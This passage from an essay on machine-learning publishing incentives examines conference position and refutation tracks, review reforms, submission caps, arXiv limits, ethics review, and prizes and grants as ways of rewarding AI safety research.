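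This track rewards people for building tests but not for maintaining them. Reviewers check that the code for a new evaluation tool runs when the authors submit it, but nobody gets a second paper for keeping it running three years later. This may be one reason so many safety benchmarks have outdated code. The track also accepts new tests of programming skill, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that safety research is growing.

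#### Position papers

Position papers argue for a view about the field, so they suit people whose main contribution is an argument. The chance of acceptance depends on the conference. In 2025, the first year of its position track, NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 position papers that remained after withdrawals and desk rejections, or 8%, compared with 24.5% in the main track.

ICML has accepted position papers at a much higher rate. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML received 743 position papers and 23,918 main-track papers in 2026, and accepted 6,552 papers in all. RIKEN AIP's count of 6,352 acceptances matches the main track, which leaves about 200 position papers, or 27% of those submitted, almost the same as the main track's rate.

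If an acceptance is worth the same in both tracks, a position paper at NeurIPS is as rewarding as a main-track paper only if it takes about a third as long. An author who could finish a main-track project in four months would have to write the position paper in about six weeks. At ICML, the two kinds of paper would be equally rewarding if they took the same time. A new track therefore does little for neglected work if it has very few places.

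Position papers have also become harder to circulate. arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post papers before review, now requires outside peer review for position papers and literature reviews in computer science. According to The Decoder, arXiv says this isn't technically a new rule, since moderators had always accepted such papers only at their discretion. Research papers on the social effects of technology are unaffected. But a position paper that NeurIPS rejects may now have to be accepted at another venue before many people read or cite it.

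#### A track for refutations

In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a conference track for work that corrects earlier papers. They describe an award-winning 2022 ICML paper that claimed a method for condensing training data also protected privacy. Other researchers replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that the paper's proof relied on assumptions stronger than its conclusion.

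Researchers get little credit for such corrections at present. A critique of one famous paper on adversarial examples has about 2% of the original's citations. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because its inventors hadn't tuned the standard one properly. He described this on social media but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field wouldn't value it.

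A refutations track would raise *v* for this work by giving it the status of a conference paper. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent replication, so safety research could use more of this work. The track would also make exaggerated capability claims riskier. NeurIPS 2026 had no such track, though some of this work fits under Negative Results or among the audits in Evaluations & Datasets.

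Critics would have their own reasons to exaggerate, however, since the quickest way to get noticed would be to attack a famous paper or a rival. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest involving the criticised authors in the review, which would help catch unfair attacks but also let those authors obstruct fair ones. They acknowledge that their proposal relies partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of their examples are critiques by Schaeffer's own teams. A trial at one conference could show whether reviewers can tell good refutations from bad ones.

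### Changing how papers are judged

Xu and colleagues recommend that conferences publish acceptance rates by area and by review score, which would be the simplest reform in this group. They found that an ICLR paper on chain-of-thought had an even chance of acceptance with an average score of about 4.9, while a paper on activation functions, a basic component of neural networks, needed about 5.8. Area chairs may have good reasons for this difference, but outsiders can't check them. Xu and colleagues also want each area to state its criteria.

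Researchers can already calculate these rates for ICLR because its records are public. The team tried to do the same for NeurIPS 2024 but found the public sample too selective, so NeurIPS would have to release the figures itself. Doing so would take little effort and would help supply the acceptance rate for safety papers, which is missing from the argument about bias.

Publishing acceptance rates by area could distort them, though. Authors would learn which area label gives a paper the best chance, and area chairs might feel pressure to accept the same share of papers in every area, even if one area had weaker papers.

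Conferences can also match reviewers to the kind of contribution a paper makes, as ACL did in 2023. Unusual kinds of paper did better that year, which is the most encouraging result of any reviewing reform discussed here, though the matching may not explain all of the gain. Matching affects *p* without lowering the standard. Its main limit is the supply of reviewers, because a conference can't match a paper on scheming to experts if most of them wrote it or have recently worked with its authors.

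Conferences can test changes to peer review with randomized experiments, as ICML did in 2026. It randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a policy that banned reviewers from using language models or one that let them use models to understand a paper and polish a review. Kim and colleagues found that the policy had almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Many reviewers broke the rules, including 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban, so the experiment measured the effect of the policy more than the effect of the models. ICML could use the same design to test whether matching reviewers to papers by contribution type helps safety papers.

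#### Rewarding reviewers

Reviewers do the work for little reward, and few face any penalty for doing it badly. Zhong (2026), in *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?*, proposes a currency that researchers could earn and spend at several conferences. The suggested prices include:

| Earning points | Points | Spending points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 | Decline a reviewing duty | 5 |
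| Emergency review | 2 | Excuse a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| Outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Ask for another expert reviewer in a disputed case | 50 |
| | | Free registration | 100 |

An extra expert reviewer could help safety researchers whose papers go to reviewers from other fields. But someone who writes four ordinary reviews at each of the three main conferences earns 12 points a year, and at the current rate would need more than four years to earn one. Newcomers would start with no points, while established researchers could use theirs to get their own papers a second look. Changing the number of points required would reduce this problem but not remove it.

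Conferences have tried simpler rewards and penalties. Agarwal and colleagues promised free registration to the top quarter of reviewers at ICML 2026. In 2025 CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had abandoned their reviewing or done it extremely badly. Zhong argues that such a harsh penalty can deal only with the most blatant cases, not with a reviewer who asks every author for "more experiments". That reviewer may be a bigger problem for safety researchers, because they can almost always run one more test.

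*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a second person check an important criticism before it can influence the decision. A reviewer who called an evaluation too limited, for example, would have to support the claim. The proposal accepts that nobody can verify a paper's novelty or significance at the time of review, so the second person would check only whether the reviewer has justified the judgment. These checks would add work to a system that is already short of reviewers.

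ICML 2026 used a less labor-intensive safeguard for authors with several papers. They ranked their own submissions, and the conference flagged papers whose review scores differed sharply from that ranking. This could help an unusual safety paper that its authors know is their best, but it can't help a student who submits only one paper.

#### Cheaper first-stage screening

At present every paper gets about three full reviews, even though conferences reject most papers. Arbuzov and colleagues propose to read all papers briefly and only the most promising ones in full. For every 1,000 submissions, their design works as follows:

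1. An AI system checks whether each paper is clear and free of basic errors, and turns back about 200.
2. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, covering its problem, idea, claimed result and evidence. The authors correct it.
3. Each submission supplies one of its authors as a reader. Readers rank random sets of ten summaries from best to worst, so that 20 people judge each paper.
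4. The top 300 papers get three full reviews each, and the conference accepts 245 of them.

Ranking the summaries takes 1,600 hours and the full reviews take 1,800, compared with 6,000 hours for reviewing every paper in full. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% are accepted 95.5% of the time, up from 74% today. When they raised the noise to the level of ICLR 2027, the design still accepted 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% for three full reviews.

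No conference has tried the whole design. Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA telescope rank one another's proposals in sets of ten, and their rankings followed broadly the same trends as those of expert panels. But telescope proposals are short, so these rankings don't test the simulations' assumption that someone who reads a summary of a machine-learning paper judges it about as well as a reviewer who reads all of it. The design would also leave 700 of every 1,000 papers without a written review.

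The design could be a particular problem for safety papers because it sends summaries to random readers. If safety papers make up 8% of submissions, probably only one or two of the 20 people ranking a safety paper would have submitted one themselves. Readers can quickly grasp a record score from a summary, but they can't easily tell how carefully a team looked for ways its safeguard might fail. The simulations can't show any resulting bias because they count shared tastes as quality. A conference could reduce the risk by giving each paper some readers from its own area.

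### Limiting volume

Conferences have mostly responded to the growing number of submissions by limiting who can submit and how much. For 2027, ICLR introduced limits of 20 papers per author and one paper per author on which nobody has the publication record needed to review. CVPR has similar rules, while STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose a much lower cap. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), a paper whose authors don't provide a qualified reviewer or chair has to enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity.

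| Venue | Limit |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author, and one without a qualified reviewer |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 papers per author, and one without a qualified reviewer |
| STOC 2027 | 5 papers per author |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | A qualified reviewer or chair for each paper, or a lottery |
| arXiv, from October 2026 | Two papers a month per submitter |

The number of papers ICLR reviewed more than doubled for its 2027 meeting despite the caps. It might have grown even more without them, but the higher cap, 20 papers, can't have made much difference, because fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. The chairs don't consider 20 a reasonable number. They chose it partly to protect junior researchers, who can't always control how many papers list their supervisor as an author.

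Zhong suspects that caps mainly change who appears on a paper. At ICLR 2025 the busiest author was on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than seven. Under a cap, a senior researcher can take their name off less important papers, and the students can still submit them. The rule for new authors gives them a reason to add a qualified researcher who did none of the work. ICLR's chairs acknowledge this risk and say they are watching for it.

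Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's rule for new authors and two stricter limits:

| Limit | Reviewing hours saved | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Every paper needs an author with a past acceptance | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 89% | 29% |

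In the simulation, the newest authors make up only 29% of the total and are as able as the rest. The rules based on past acceptances therefore block many newcomers without improving the selection. If safety research attracts more newcomers than other topics, these rules will affect it more. ICLR's version still lets everyone submit one paper, and most safety fellows work with a mentor who has published before, so it probably does little harm. The lottery at ACL Rolling Review could do more, because even a newcomer's only paper may go unreviewed.

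A tight cap on submissions would change the incentives, unlike the current caps. If a researcher could submit only one paper, the excellent paper in the earlier example would have a 61% chance of acceptance and a median one 21%, so there would be no point in writing three median papers instead. Submissions would then be scarcer than months of work, and *c* would matter much less. In the earlier invented example, the six-month safety project and the four-month capability project would both be worth 35 points per submission.

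This would give slow, careful research an advantage only if the other conferences had tight caps too, because people would otherwise send their extra papers there. But in the simulation, the limit of two papers per lead author kept about 6% of the best papers from reaching a reviewer.

#### The cap on preprints

arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to do about AI-assisted writing. Submissions had grown from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month had also produced almost 9,000 support requests.

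Submissions to arXiv rose again in October, by 4% to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Doubling every two years means growing by about 3% a month, so the author cap had no visible effect on the total in its first month. But one month is a short trial, and the total includes physics and mathematics as well as machine learning.

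The cap is easy to get around. As the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting. Someone working alone can still post 24 papers a year. The cap also doesn't change the reward for publishing, so people with a strong reason to produce more papers will look for ways to do so.

Some venues now check whether authors understand their own work. STOC requires a video with each submission and makes submissions public under their authors' names. An editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invited authors to discuss ten papers headed for desk rejection, and the journal reports that most couldn't answer basic or technical questions. Such checks deter careless submissions far more than careful ones, which a cap can't do. They also take up editors' time and would be difficult to run for 40,000 submissions.

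### Tying rewards to social consequences

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists in the Future of Computing Academy proposed making social consequences part of peer review. Authors would have to discuss the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits, and reviewers would hold back papers that didn't. A harmful project could still be published if its authors were open about the harm, but the group said funders should consider whether to pay for projects whose harms seemed to outweigh their benefits.

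In 2020, NeurIPS adopted the disclosure part of the proposal by Hecht's group by requiring impact statements, but there is little sign that authors chose different projects. The group also wanted reviewers to predict how people will use a method, which many of them can't do well because it takes different skills from judging whether the method works.

In 2020 Stanford introduced an Ethics and Society Review for a programme of AI grants. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they plan to reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields comments and can ask for changes. Researchers don't receive the money until they complete the review, so anyone who needs the grant has to take part.

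In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford described the review's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals. The concerns it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

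The Stanford figure is better evidence of an effect on research than anything from the conferences. At ICLR, only 17% of the flagged papers that researchers could trace had changed in substance. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Stanford researchers were reporting on themselves to the people who ran the review, and a change as small as adding one adviser could count as influencing a design. For ICLR, Nishi and colleagues compared the papers themselves. A fairer test would compare Stanford's final projects with the original proposals, and with proposals to a similar programme that had no review.

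The main advantage of Stanford's approach is that it reviews projects before they start, when researchers can still change their data or methods. It works less well for changing the direction of the field, because the panel improves projects that researchers have already chosen and doesn't offer more money for safety projects than for capability projects. It also can't reach companies that pay for their own research. A funder could go further by asking applicants how much their project might speed up general capabilities and considering the answer when choosing what to fund.

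### Rewarding safety research outside the main conferences

The remaining reforms don't change the conferences but offer safety researchers other rewards. Prizes are the quickest to set up. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, asked for ideas on how to get an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Arguments that need no experiments are hard to publish at a conference, but this contest rewarded them. However, someone applying for a university job can't easily use such a prize in place of a paper.

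A prize also needs judges who can recognise the work it is meant to reward. The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger language models perform worse. It awarded eleven third prizes but no first or second prizes. Other researchers soon found that performance on several of the winning tasks improved again with still larger models. The organisers and winners still published a paper from the contest in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so the prize also led to an ordinary academic reward.

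A grant can let a researcher spend a year on a question that reviewers may not like. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and the British government's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment. But if the researcher needs a university job when the grant ends, the missing conference papers will matter again. A few large funders can also impose their own taste on a small field, as reviewers can.

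Few of the safety papers in the 2026 census had a visible tie to outside support, so that support doesn't seem to explain most of the growth in safety research at the conferences. The money may have mattered more for work that never reaches a conference, which the census doesn't count.

#### The risk of isolation

A safety paper is more likely to get expert reviewers at a dedicated venue. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning has met since 2023, and the fairness conference now called FAccT has met since 2018. But an acceptance at such a venue may be worth less to an employer. Suppose a dedicated venue accepts half of its submissions and each acceptance is worth 40 points, while a main conference accepts a quarter and each is worth 100. The expected value of a submission would be 20 points at the dedicated venue and 25 at the main conference. University rankings that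 count only selected conferences add to this disadvantage.

Separate venues could also keep safety research away from the people who build AI systems. A capability researcher at NeurIPS may come across a poster on deception, but is unlikely to travel to another conference to find it. Safety and ethics researchers rarely collaborate even though their fields are close, but separate venues may not be the cause.

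Journals whose papers can be presented at the main conferences may be a good compromise. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* takes papers all year and judges them mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. It doesn't require a paper to be important to the whole field. Some of its papers can also be presented at the main conferences, including 64 at NeurIPS in 2026. A safety team could therefore spend an extra four months on testing without missing a deadline, and still present the work to a general audience. Few papers reach the conference this way, since the 88 from all journals equalled about 1% of the main track. *Transactions* is also under pressure from rising submissions, and introduced yearly quotas for authors in 2026.

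#### The risk of relabelling

Any reward for safety research gives people a reason to describe other work as safety research. The easiest way is to report a safety score that rises with general capability, as scores on many of the older benchmarks examined in *Safetywashing* did. A team that makes a model better at following instructions, for example, can truthfully say that the model now does what people intend.

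Some work is hard to classify as safety or capability research, even for careful judges. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gave one of the top prizes in its SafeBench competition to Cybench, which measures how well AI agents can solve hacking challenges. Governments and developers need such tests to know when a model has become dangerous, but a developer can also use the score as a target for improving its models. ICLR 2025 also selected Cybench for an oral presentation, so the prize went to work that the conference was already rewarding.

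Funders can make it harder to relabel capability research as safety research by asking whether a more capable model would have shown the same safety improvement without the safety work. Applicants could compare two versions of the same model, or show that safety improved more than the model's capability score would predict. This rule would exclude many weak projects with little effort. But funders who applied it too strictly would also have rejected the early research on training with human feedback, which was valuable to later safety research.
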